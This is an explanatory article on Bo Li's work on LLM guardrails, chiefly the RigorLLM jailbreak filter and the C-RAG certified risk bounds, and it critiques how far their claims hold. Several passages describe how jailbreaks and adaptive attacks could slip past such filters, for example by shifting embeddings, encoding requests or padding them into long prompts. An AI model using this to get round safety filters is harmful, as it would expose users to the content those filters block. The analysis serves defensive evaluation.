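# Bo Li's research on guardrails for large language models: RigorLLM, C-RAG and provable guarantees

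## Bo Li, LLM guardrails and what a provable guarantee means

Bo Li is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who studies how machine-learning systems fail under attack and how to prove limits on those failures. For large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, her group builds guardrails, which are separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It also derives mathematical bounds on how badly a model's output can go wrong. Each line of work produced a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The first presented RigorLLM, a guardrail that the group tested against attacks. In the second, *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), with Li as the last author, proved an upper bound on the risk of a common way of running LLMs. Li has long held that safeguards should come with guarantees, but how far her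 own guardrails do depends a good deal on what "guarantee" means.

Bo Li received her doctorate from Vanderbilt University in 2016, did postdoctoral work at Berkeley with the security researcher Dawn Song, and joined the Illinois faculty in 2018, according to the *Bo Li* page of the University of Chicago, where she has also held a research post. Much of her earlier work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong, and certified robustness, which aims to prove that no alteration below a given size can do so.

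Li also co-founded Virtue AI, which sells guardrails and automated attack testing to businesses, and was its chief executive until mid-2026. The company raised $30 million, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). In June 2026, Meta's AI division hired Li, Song and a third co-founder, Sanmi Koyejo, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI named its head of sales, Sohaib Shaikh, as the new chief executive in *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*. On October 2, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup, and that a spokesperson attributed the decision to clashing work styles.

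Li had a commercial interest in guardrails for a good part of the period in which this research appeared. That is a reason to examine benchmark results more closely, because the people who build a filter often also choose the attacks used to test it. It is no reason to doubt a proof, since anyone can check one line by line.

### Guardrails, jailbreaks and retrieval

Developers usually make an LLM safe by training it further, after it has learned to predict text, until it tends to decline requests for, say, a bomb recipe. The refusal then depends on the same network that writes the answers. A guardrail sits outside that network. It checks the user's input, the model's output or both, and flags or blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. The model itself doesn't need to change, so a bank and a hospital can apply different rules to the same model. Li presented refusal training and guardrails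 as separate components of a safe system, along with attack testing, in her talk slides *Risk Assessment, Safety Enhancement, and Guardrails for Generative Models*.

A separate guardrail adds a delay to every request, which is why Virtue AI advertises an average delay of under 10 milliseconds. It also makes mistakes of its own, either missing harmful text or blocking harmless text. A filter that blocks everything would catch all harmful text, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

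A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model, or the guardrail in front of it, let harmful content through. It may be a role-play story, or a string of seemingly meaningless characters that an optimisation program found by trial and error. Li's slides include results from 2023 showing that jailbreaking prompts raised the probability of toxic text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to almost 100%, despite their refusal training. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, and Li suggested that this was because it followed the jailbreak's instructions more faithfully. Those models are old now, but the abstract of *C-SafeGen*, a 2025 paper from her group, still starts from the premise that attackers can jailbreak models which have had safety training. That is the reason for adding a guardrail as a second line of defence, although a guardrail is usually a trained classifier too, and an attacker can craft inputs against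 it in much the same way.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) mainly addresses a different failure, in which the model gives a fluent but false answer. A RAG system keeps a store of documents or worked examples. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The system finds the stored texts nearest to the query and adds them to the prompt before the LLM answers. How much this helps depends on what is in the store. Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), a July 2026 profile of Li and her company, describes how a model can turn old or wrong files in a company's knowledge base into summaries that look authoritative.

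### A perfect test record and a proof

Suppose a filter catches all 100 jailbreaks it is tested on. This is empirical resilience, which means good performance against the attacks tried, with no proof about others. What one can conclude about a 101st attack depends on where that attack comes from.

Suppose the 100 attacks were independent random draws from a fixed source, and the next attack comes from the same source. If the filter misses a share $p$ of the attacks in that source, its chance of catching all 100 is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 4.8% at $p = 0.03$. A filter that misses 3% or more would therefore get a perfect record less than 5% of the time, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is under 3%.

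That is already a small certificate. The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee depends on attacks being drawn at random from last year's. A real attacker tries things until one works and then uses it a thousand times, and the miss rate for that attack may be 100%.

A certificate, or provable guarantee, is a mathematical proof that a stated quantity stays within a stated bound under stated assumptions. For example, the developer of a question-answering system might measure its loss, a score from 0 (perfect) to 1 (useless), on a calibration set of examples with known answers. From those measurements, the developer can prove that, with 95% confidence, the average loss on queries from the same source is at most 0.2. Unlike test results alone, this bound covers untried queries. However, one answer in five could still be useless, and the guarantee no longer applies if queries come from a different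 source.

Any certificate, then, has to name:

- The quantity bounded. An average loss is a different thing from the worst possible loss, and a bound on harmful output leaves open whether the system is any use.
- The assumptions. These may limit what an attacker can do, or require that future queries resemble the ones used for calibration.
- The confidence. In the example, 95% means that if the developer repeated the calibration many times with fresh samples, at most one time in twenty would the resulting bound be too low. It does not mean that any particular answer has a 95% chance of being safe.

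Li's older field shows how much turns on these choices. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey whose first author was her doctoral student Linyi Li, set out what a certificate for an image classifier looks like. Take an image $x_0$ with the correct label $y_0$. An attacker may alter the image however they like, so long as the result $x$ stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The classifier $f$ gives every possible label a score. For each wrong label $y'$, the verifier looks for the smallest lead that the correct label can have anywhere in the permitted region:

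$$\min_{x:\ \|x-x_0\|<\epsilon}\ \left[\,f(x)_{y_0}-f(x)_{y'}\,\right]$$

If this minimum is above zero for every wrong label, no alteration inside the region can change the classifier's answer, even one produced by an attack nobody has invented yet. Ordinary defences lack this property, and Linyi Li and colleagues observed that attackers can usually break them again by adapting.

The proof takes a lot of computation. Solving the problem exactly is NP-complete, meaning researchers know of no fast general method, and the exact verifiers in the survey worked only on networks for very small images. Faster methods compute a lower limit on the minimum, but that limit is often so loose that they fail to certify images that are safe. The methods that scaled to ordinary photographs were mostly probabilistic. They certify a modified classifier that works on randomly noised copies of the image, with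 a small chance, for instance 0.1%, of certifying an image that an attacker could exploit.

None of this carries over easily to jailbreaks. An attacker who wants a bomb recipe does not have to stay within a small distance of any particular prompt, because they can rewrite the whole request, translate it, or wrap it in a story. Kang and colleagues instead certified the average risk over queries from a source, using a method similar to the 100-attack calculation above. They extended the bound to cover limited differences between the queries used for calibration and those met in use (distribution shift). The word "certified" is used for both this average and a worst case over everything an attacker may do, though the two are very different quantities. A reader who knows the word from the image work could easily expect too much of it in the language work.

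### What Li has said about guarantees

Li described a general form of the approach used for image classifiers in a June 2023 interview for her department's news page (Seidlitz, 2023, *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI*). She said it is "almost impossible" to call a system "trustworthy against any arbitrary attack". Researchers therefore have to "characterize our threat model in a precise way", meaning specify what the attacker can do, and define what trustworthy means for the task at hand. Only then can they build a system with "guarantees for the metrics you care about".

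In the same article, Li made a bolder claim about the ACTION Institute, a new cybersecurity institute in which she was taking part. She said that its protection and guarantees "will hold against unforeseen attacks, as well". This does not necessarily contradict her earlier remark, because a certificate for an image does cover unforeseen attacks, provided they stay inside the permitted region. Without that condition, Li would be promising what she had just called almost impossible.

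Later papers address the lack of guarantees. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that provable control of an LLM's risks is "particularly important before the deployment of LLMs", especially where safety is critical. The abstract of *C-SafeGen*, a method for making a model's output safer during generation, calls rigorous safety guarantees "crucial for the universal deployment of LLMs" and for showing that a system complies with regulation.

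Li's talk slides, which were online by September 2024, are more precise than those sentences about which piece of work has which property. In them she asks "Can we provide certification on the generation risks of LLMs or RAG?" and answers with the theorems from Kang and colleagues. Her defence against jailbreaks was in a different paper at that point. She describes that defence, the RigorLLM guardrail, as accurate and "resilient against potential jailbreaking attacks", and supports this with test results.

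Li's later talk *Guarding the Age of Agents*, whose full title includes "Security Certification", is about AI agents, which are LLM systems that take actions such as browsing or sending email. In the abstract, she described a guardrail that extracts rules from written security policies and checks an agent's actions against them, and called the result a "verifiable safety model". "Verifiable" here seems to mean that one can check an action against an explicit rule. That is useful, but weaker than a proof that the agent's risk stays below a specific number. SecurityWeek listed among Virtue AI's products customizable agents "designed with safety and security guarantees". This marketing language is looser still, because the phrase doesn't specify a quantity, assumptions or a confidence level.

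By 2026 Li was speaking mostly as the head of a company, and her emphasis had shifted to testing and monitoring. In Computer Weekly's interview *Virtue AI*, online by June, she said that "many of the most serious AI risks only emerge after deployment", once systems use tools and act on their own. She recommended continuous red-teaming, in which developers attack their own system to find its weak points, and protection while the system runs. Leiphone's July profile gives the same reasoning, that a company also needs live detection because no test can cover every real situation. It also lists the measurements Virtue AI uses to judge its products, including the share of attacks blocked, the false-alarm rate and the delay. Her academic project for Schmidt Sciences, according to the funder's *Bo Li* page, is also on automated red-teaming.

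Li seems to have qualified her view more than changed it, and most of the qualification was already there in 2023. If a guarantee holds only within a stated threat model, someone has to watch for anything outside it. Her emphasis did shift as her audience changed from reviewers who reward theorems to customers who want to know whether they can deploy the system.

The two positions are still in tension on one point. Kang and colleagues want developers to certify risk before deployment, but their kind of certificate depends on a calibration set collected beforehand. If many of the most serious risks appear only after deployment, those are the risks the set is least likely to contain.

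## RigorLLM: a content filter built to withstand jailbreaks

RigorLLM, the guardrail that Li called resilient in her talk slides, classifies every prompt in two ways and averages the results. A language model trained for the task classifies the text as safe or unsafe, and a k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier labels it using the labels of the k known examples closest to it. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RigorLLM*, reported that it caught 99% to 100% of harmful prompts under four attacks, and wrote of its "unparalleled resilience". They proved no guarantees for RigorLLM, so the evidence for its resilience comes only from tests.

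The RigorLLM paper compares its filter with four existing ones. OpenAI's Moderation API is a classifier trained on categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. Google's Perspective API scores text for toxicity, insults, threats and similar traits. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, prompts an LLM to decide whether a user's request is unsafe. LlamaGuard, from Meta, is a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and then name the type of harm.

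Yuan and colleagues noted that classifiers with a fixed list of categories tend to miss harmful content outside the list, such as fraud. They also noted that filters built on an LLM can handle a wider range of requests, but may well be vulnerable to the same attack strings that work on chatbots.

### Filling in the map of harmful text

KNN compares a prompt with labelled examples, which Yuan and colleagues gathered in 20 harmful categories and one benign category. Eleven of the harmful categories came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Another eight came from a dataset that OpenAI published for testing moderation, and the last came from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. The benign examples included 1,000 factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset and 80 queries from MT-bench, a test for chatbots.

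RigorLLM uses LlamaGuard to turn each example into an embedding. Yuan and colleagues ran each text through LlamaGuard and recorded the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). RigorLLM also uses LlamaGuard's own classification later on.

HEx-PHI has only about 30 instructions per category, so a new harmful prompt could easily land far from all of them. To fill the gaps, Yuan and colleagues generated additional points for each harmful category. They gave every candidate text $x$ an energy, which is low when the text has the properties they wanted:

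$$E(x) = -\lambda_{\text{sim}}\, f_{\text{sim}}(x) - \lambda_{\text{flu}}\, f_{\text{flu}}(x)$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each property counts. The similarity term adds up how closely the embedding $e_x$ of the candidate points in the same direction as the embeddings $e_{y_1}, \dots, e_{y_n}$ of the known examples in the category:

$$f_{\text{sim}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_x \cdot e_{y_i}}{\|e_x\|\,\|e_{y_i}\|}$$

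The fluency term compares the candidate, position by position, with what an ordinary language model (Llama 2) would expect to come next. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$f_{\text{flu}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{CE}\big(p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\ \text{softmax}(x_t)\big)$$

Without the fluency term, the search could drift to points that score well on similarity but correspond to nothing anyone would write.

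To find low-energy candidates, the method uses Langevin dynamics, which means taking repeated small steps downhill in energy and adding some random noise $\epsilon$ at each step:

$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} - \eta \nabla E(x^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The noise spreads the samples over the low-energy region, whereas plain descent would tend to cluster them at a few points.

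Steps like these need a smooth space, and text isn't smooth because there is nothing halfway between two words. RigorLLM therefore represents each position in a candidate as a set of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Normally one would have to pick an actual token for each position at the end, which can spoil a good candidate. RigorLLM skips this step because KNN only uses embeddings, and the encoder can compute one directly from the probabilities.

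In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues write that the distance between the generated data and the validation data is "bounded". The similarity term rewards closeness, but they don't state or prove a numerical bound.

### From prompt to verdict

Take the worked case in the paper, a request of the type that LlamaGuard's categories call "Criminal Planning", with an attack string on the end. RigorLLM first appends a protective suffix, a fixed string that the developers compute once in advance. To find it, Yuan and colleagues tuned two strings against each other on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. The attacking string should make the chatbot comply with a harmful request $s$, and the protective string should prevent this:

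$$\min_{s_{\text{safe}}}\ \max_{s_{\text{adv}}}\ p(\text{comply} \mid s \oplus s_{\text{adv}} \oplus s_{\text{safe}})$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining strings. The researchers adjusted one string while holding the other fixed, alternated for a set number of steps, and then discarded the attacking string. This procedure only approximates the solution to the minimax formula, so it doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee. Even an exact solution would concern Vicuna's compliance, not the filter's verdict.

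Next, an LLM writes $m$ paraphrases and summaries of the prompt, which gives $m+1$ versions $s_0, \dots, s_m$ including the original. For each version, KNN outputs a probability for every category, $q_{\text{knn}}$, and LlamaGuard does the same, $q_{\text{llm}}$. The system averages over the versions and then takes a weighted average of the two classifiers:

$$p(c) = \frac{\alpha}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m} q_{\text{knn}}(c \mid s_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m} q_{\text{llm}}(c \mid s_i)$$

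(The paper's denominators have $m$ instead of $m+1$, presumably by mistake.) To make a yes-or-no decision, RigorLLM sums $p(c)$ over the harmful categories and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold.

In the worked case, LlamaGuard alone gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.073, so it would have let the prompt through, while KNN gave 0.938. With equal weights, the average would be 0.506. Adding the protective suffix raised KNN's figure to 1.0 and LlamaGuard's to 0.202, for an average of 0.601. LlamaGuard would still have missed the prompt on its own. Even with the suffix, KNN's weight, $\alpha$, would have to be above about 0.37 for the system to flag the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

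Yuan and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $k$ by trying a grid of values and keeping those that performed best. They don't specify which data they used. If they used the test data, the reported results are somewhat better than RigorLLM would achieve on new data.

KNN got the answer right even though its embeddings came from the network that got it wrong. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is possible because an attack string changes how a model responds to a request without changing what the request means. If so, the request's embedding with the string added should stay close to that of the plain request, among the harmful examples.

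A little geometry shows what this argument needs. Suppose the plain request lies at distance $d_h$ from the nearest harmful example and at a larger distance $d_b$ from the nearest benign one, and the attack string moves the embedding by $\delta$. The harmful example is now at most $d_h + \delta$ away and the benign one at least $d_b - \delta$. With $k = 1$, the label cannot change as long as

$$\delta < \frac{d_b - d_h}{2}$$

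The generated examples help because they tend to make $d_h$ smaller, so one could prove something about KNN within the embedding space. A guarantee for the whole filter would also need a limit on $\delta$, since the encoder is a large neural network and some string might move the embedding a long way. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on the robustness of KNN, but they neither bound $\delta$ nor report measurements of it.

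They do make a good case for averaging the two scores. NeMo Guardrails can also retrieve similar known examples, but it adds them to the prompt of an LLM, which makes the final classification. In one attack that Yuan and colleagues examined, the retrieved examples correctly indicated a request for misinformation, but the LLM still classified the request as an ordinary task. In RigorLLM, KNN's score goes directly into the average, so the LLM can't override it in this way.

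### Accuracy on ordinary prompts

Yuan and colleagues first tested the filters without attacks, on 1,551 prompts from the OpenAI dataset, 522 of them harmful, and on 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, 223 of them toxic. They measured F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

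A perfect filter has an F1 of 1, and both missed harmful content and false alarms lower the score. The table also gives the detection rate from the separate attack test, which is the share of harmful prompts the filter flagged.

| Guardrail | F1, OpenAI set | F1, ToxicChat | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate, four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.765 | 0.221 | 6% | 1–5% |
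| Perspective API | 0.695 | 0.267 | 2% | 0% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.579 | 0.513 | 94% | 47–66% |
| LlamaGuard | 0.738 | 0.609 | 84% | 65–79% |
| RigorLLM | 0.791 | 0.749 | 100% | 99–100% |

The paper reports a 23% improvement on ToxicChat relative to LlamaGuard's score of 0.609. RigorLLM scored 0.749, an absolute gain of 14 points. That is a big gain, but RigorLLM still makes plenty of errors. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have caught about 167 of the 223 toxic prompts, missed 56, and wrongly flagged 56 of the 777 harmless ones.

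Some of RigorLLM's gain may come from familiarity with ToxicChat. Yuan and colleagues had 1,000 records from ToxicChat's training data as validation data, and added samples from them to RigorLLM's examples. They used LlamaGuard unmodified, without these examples. They raise the same objection about OpenAI's API, which did well on the OpenAI set partly because OpenAI had trained it on similar data with the same categories.

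RigorLLM has a small lead on the OpenAI set, scoring 0.841 on AUPRC, a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, against 0.836 for OpenAI's API and 0.816 for LlamaGuard. *AEGIS* (2024), a paper on a different guardrail, reports 0.856 for OpenAI's API and 0.845 for LlamaGuard on the same dataset, both higher than RigorLLM's score. The samples probably differed, since Yuan and colleagues had set aside 129 prompts, but a lead of half a point doesn't mean much when the baselines vary by more than that between the two papers. RigorLLM's lead on ToxicChat is better supported, because *AEGIS* reports an F1 of 0.58 for LlamaGuard there, close to Yuan and colleagues' figure.

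### Detection under attack

For the attack test, Yuan and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set for jailbreak research. They attached each of three attack strings, two of them from earlier work, to all 100 requests. For a fourth attack, they computed a separate text for each request. The attacks had been optimised against the open chatbots Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2.

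RigorLLM is best compared with LlamaGuard, which caught 84% of the plain requests and between 65% and 79% under attack. RigorLLM missed a single request under one of the attacks. The OpenAI and Perspective APIs missed nearly all the requests even without an adversarial string attached, so their very low figures have little to do with jailbreaks. Many of these requests probably fall outside the categories that the two APIs cover.

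Yuan and colleagues then removed one part of RigorLLM at a time:

| Version | F1, OpenAI set | Detection rate, four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.791 | 99–100% |
| Without KNN | 0.765 | 72–81% |
| Without LlamaGuard's verdict | 0.731 | 99–100% |
| Without paraphrases and summaries | 0.723 | 99–100% |
| Without the protective suffix | 0.784 | 96–100% |

Nearly all the resistance to these attacks comes from KNN. The suffix adds at most four points, and the paraphrases add nothing, although they contribute the most to accuracy on ordinary prompts. Yuan and colleagues describe the third version as RigorLLM "without LlamaGuard", which could mislead readers because that version's KNN still uses LlamaGuard's embeddings. An operator would still have to run LlamaGuard, and a flaw in its internal representation could affect both scores.

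The full system took 1.02 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, with three rewrites of each prompt. It took 0.96 seconds without KNN, so the part that helps most against attacks adds only 0.06 seconds. A second is a long delay for a filter in front of a live chatbot, and about a hundred times what Virtue AI now advertises for its products.

### How far the resilience claim goes

All four attacks were made to fool other models, and Yuan and colleagues tested whether they would also fool RigorLLM. This is a realistic test of an attacker who copies a known jailbreak. An attacker who knows how RigorLLM works would target its weak point by looking for text that moves the embedding away from the harmful examples. Such an attacker could practise offline, because LlamaGuard and RigorLLM's code are both public. Yuan and colleagues concede that strong adaptive attacks might succeed, and leave them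 to future work.

The test also included few distinct attacks. Three of the four each attached a single string to 100 requests. A perfect score on one of these is good evidence that RigorLLM catches similar requests with that string, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a new string. The fourth attack used 100 different texts, but they all came from one method. RigorLLM was also prepared for the string attacks, because Yuan and colleagues computed its protective suffix with the same algorithm that produced the three strings.

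A more basic gap is that the attack test contained only harmful prompts, so it gives no false-alarm rate. RigorLLM's F1 scores show that it doesn't flag every ordinary prompt, but it might flag any prompt that ends in a strange string, harmful or not. Perspective's results suggest that this can happen. When Yuan and colleagues lowered Perspective's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, it caught 38% of the plain requests and 72% of the same requests with one of the attack strings attached, presumably because it was reacting to the string itself. The paper doesn't test RigorLLM on harmless prompts with the same strings attached, which would have settled whether it does something similar.

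Yuan and colleagues present RigorLLM as a filter for both inputs and outputs, but these tests used only prompts, so it is unclear how well it screens a chatbot's answers.

### Evidence since 2024

These 2024 results compare RigorLLM with the filters of that time, and newer versions have since replaced several of them. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark based on written safety policies, reports an average F1 of 0.130 for the original LlamaGuard across 27 categories drawn from the EU's AI Act, compared with 0.478 for LlamaGuard 2. RigorLLM uses the original LlamaGuard for its embeddings and for one of its two predictions, so an operator today would at least want to replace it with a newer model and retest the system.

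Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of RigorLLM in 2025 or 2026, and Li's group moved on to another filter, R²-Guard. Later comparisons have mostly covered single downloadable models, while RigorLLM is a pipeline of several parts. One comparison, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), tested ten guardrail models and found a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. It suggests that the models may have seen benchmark prompts in training. KNN could have a similar problem, since it classifies prompts by their similarity to stored examples, and Yuan and colleagues report no check for near-duplicates between those examples and the AdvBench requests.

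Work by other groups gives some support to the idea behind RigorLLM's KNN. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that also classifies embeddings, but with a different encoder and classifier. It caught all 60 harmful prompts with added token noise, which fits the argument that such noise leaves the meaning intact. It also caught all 100 prompts that hid the request in an encoding, but only after a preprocessing step had decoded them. It needed a much lower threshold to catch every prompt in a third type of attack, which restructures the request. The argument for KNN assumes that the encoder can still capture the request's meaning, which an attacker can try to prevent.

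Long prompts may be another weak spot. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) applied nearest-neighbour search to the internal states of an off-the-shelf LLM, using a small bank of safe and unsafe prompts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) then tested that method on inputs of different lengths. It reported AUROC, the probability that the filter ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. For the part of kNNGuard that uses the LLM's last-token states, AUROC on harmful content fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on those over 1,000 tokens. The internal states shift as a text gets longer, so a long prompt is no longer close to the short examples it should match. A single harmful passage can also get lost when one list of numbers represents a whole document.

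RigorLLM also takes its embeddings from the last token. It may be less affected, because its encoder was trained for moderation and it has far more examples to compare prompts with, but nobody appears to have checked. Ronchetti found that the problem can be at least partly fixed without retraining. Adding a separate bank of longer examples and scoring the prompt at regular intervals brought AUROC on long prompts back up to 0.828.

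## C-RAG: a certified upper bound on the risk of retrieval-augmented generation

C-RAG uses a calibration set to compute an upper bound on a retrieval-augmented system's average loss. The bound, which Kang and colleagues call the conformal generation risk, holds with a chosen confidence. C-RAG has the kind of proof that RigorLLM lacks, but it addresses a different problem, since it doesn't filter anything or look for attacks.

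### Three settings and two guarantees

C-RAG controls three settings of the system: the number of stored examples it retrieves and puts in the prompt, the number of answers it generates for each query, and how similar those answers may be. If a new answer is too similar to an earlier one, the system discards the new one and tries again.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the settings with the trick question of which team won the 2020 World Cup. A version of Llama-2-7B answered that the pandemic had prevented the tournament. Given one retrieved passage about the World Cup's four-year cycle, it answered that the 2020 tournament had not yet taken place. When the researchers requested three answers, it gave that same answer in slightly different wordings. After they lowered the permitted similarity to 0.5, one of the three answers was that 2020 wasn't a World Cup year, and another was again that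 the pandemic had prevented the tournament.

C-RAG scores such a set by its best answer, so this one would score well even though it contains a false claim. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, and a user shown one of the three at random may get the wrong one. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by generating a single answer per query.

C-RAG can compute an upper bound on the average loss for a given combination of settings. It can also take the highest average loss a developer will accept and return a set of combinations guaranteed to stay below it.

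### Computing the bound

The bound for a given combination adapts a result that *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proved for prediction systems in general. Suppose a developer measures an average loss of $\hat{R} = 0.30$ on $n = 1{,}000$ calibration examples and wants 90% confidence, so the permitted chance of error is $\delta = 0.1$. The true average might be higher, because the sample might happen to have lower losses than usual. The method therefore raises a hypothetical true average $\alpha$ until a sample average of 0.30 or lower would have at most a 10% chance of occurring.

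Two inequalities limit that chance. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\text{sample average} \le \hat{R}] \le e^{-n\,h(\hat{R},\,\alpha)}, \qquad h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

and Bentkus's inequality compares the sample with $n$ tosses of a coin that comes up heads with probability $\alpha$:

$$\Pr[\text{sample average} \le \hat{R}] \le e \cdot \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat{R} \rceil\big]$$

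Setting each right-hand side to 0.1 and solving for $\alpha$ gives 0.332 from Hoeffding and 0.327 from Bentkus. Both bounds are valid, so C-RAG uses the smaller one and certifies an average loss of at most 0.327. The bound would be about 0.39 with 100 calibration examples and about 0.31 with 10,000.

Tighter bounds than this one exist. Bates and colleagues found that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound can be very loose when the loss takes values between 0 and 1, and recommended one that accounts for the variance instead.

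C-RAG finds a set of acceptable combinations using the procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each combination, it tests the hypothesis that the true average loss is above the developer's limit. The two inequalities give a p-value, which is an upper bound on the chance of seeing such a low sample average if that hypothesis were true. With many combinations, some would pass by luck, so the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among them.

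If the limit is 0.35 and the developer tries 20 combinations on the same 1,000 examples, each combination needs a p-value of at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. A combination with a measured loss of 0.30 has a p-value of about 0.001 and passes. One with a measured loss of 0.32 has a p-value of about 0.07 and fails, though it would have passed if it had been the only combination tested.

Because this test is stricter, the developer can choose any combination that passes, such as the cheapest, without losing the guarantee. By contrast, a developer who computes separate bounds for 20 combinations and picks the lowest can no longer claim 90% confidence in it, because the choice partly reflects chance.

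A third method would give tighter numbers here. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, adjust a single setting until

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

A measured loss of 0.30 on 1,000 examples would then satisfy a limit of 0.301. However, this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and has no separate confidence level. It also requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Without this condition, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. Kang and colleagues avoided the condition because it often fails in practice, as it did in one of their own results, where retrieving one example gave a slightly higher bound than retrieving none.

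### What the bound covers

Kang and colleagues write their guarantee as if it applied to a single answer. In their Proposition 1, the loss of the answer to a query $x$ with reference text $y$ is at most $\hat\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taken literally, this would mean that at least 90% of answers in the example have a loss below 0.327.

The argument doesn't support this. Both inequalities compare a sample average with a true average, and Bates and colleagues define risk as expected loss, so the 90% refers only to the bound on the average.

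If a system's loss is 1 on 30% of queries and 0 on the rest, a typical calibration set of 1,000 examples would show an average loss of about 0.30, and C-RAG would certify that the true average is below 0.327. The bound is correct, but the system still fails completely on 30% of queries, where its loss exceeds the bound.

In an appendix, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that "generations with excessive risks can exist". They suggest that more calibration examples would allow a higher confidence level and so reduce such outliers. More examples make the bound tighter or more reliable, but they don't improve the answers. With a million examples, the bound in this case would fall to about 0.301, and 30% of the answers would still fail.

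An average loss below 0.327 still means that at most 32.7% of answers can have a loss of 1. A developer who cares mainly about outright failures can score each answer as 0 or 1, which turns the certificate into a bound on the failure rate. For such scores, Bates and colleagues recommend an exact binomial calculation, which lowers the bound in the example to 0.319.

Rare but severe outputs need a different measure. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, control quantities such as the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. C-RAG would give the same certificate to the system above and to one with a loss of 0.30 on every query, but this average is 1 for the first system and 0.30 for the second. Their method generates several candidate answers and discards those that an automatic scorer rates as too harmful, using human ratings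 to set the cutoff. If no candidate is left, the system declines to answer.

### When the queries change

For distribution shift, Kang and colleagues proved a separate theorem, which they describe as the first to cover any bounded loss. It measures the shift by the Hellinger distance. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ in the calibration source $D$ and $q_i$ in the new source $Q$, the distance is

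$$H(D,Q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with no queries in common. If a new type of query, absent from the calibration source, makes up 2% of the traffic while the rest stays the same, the distance is about 0.1. At 8%, it is about 0.2.

The theorem builds on an inequality for the worst average loss at distance $\rho$ or less. If the loss has average $R_D$ and variance $V_D$ on the calibration source, then

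$$R_Q \le R_D + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-R_D) + 2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{V_D}$$

The variance matters because a shift can make difficult queries more common, which raises the average loss more if the loss varies a lot between queries. Kang and colleagues then add allowances for the error in estimating $R_D$ and $V_D$ from a finite sample. The table gives the results for 1,000 examples, an average loss of 0.30 and a variance of 0.04.

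| Hellinger distance | C-RAG's bound, 90% confidence | Earlier step in the same proof, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Even at distance 0, the bound is 0.43 instead of 0.327, so much of the increase does not come from the shift. The proof seems to include sampling error more times than necessary. An intermediate inequality already bounds the average loss on the new queries, and it gives the last column. The later steps add further allowances of the kind needed to predict from a second sample. A developer who needs only a bound on the average could stop at the intermediate inequality and get smaller figures with higher confidence.

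Choosing $\rho$ is harder, because nobody can measure the distance to queries that haven't arrived yet. The developer has to assume a limit. In the experiments, Kang and colleagues created the shifts by giving random weights to existing test examples, so they could calculate the distance exactly. The bounds held, and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. But these tests contained no new types of query, and random weights are much milder than the worst case. An attacker who sends only a new kind of jailbreak produces a distance of 1, where the theorem gives no useful bound.

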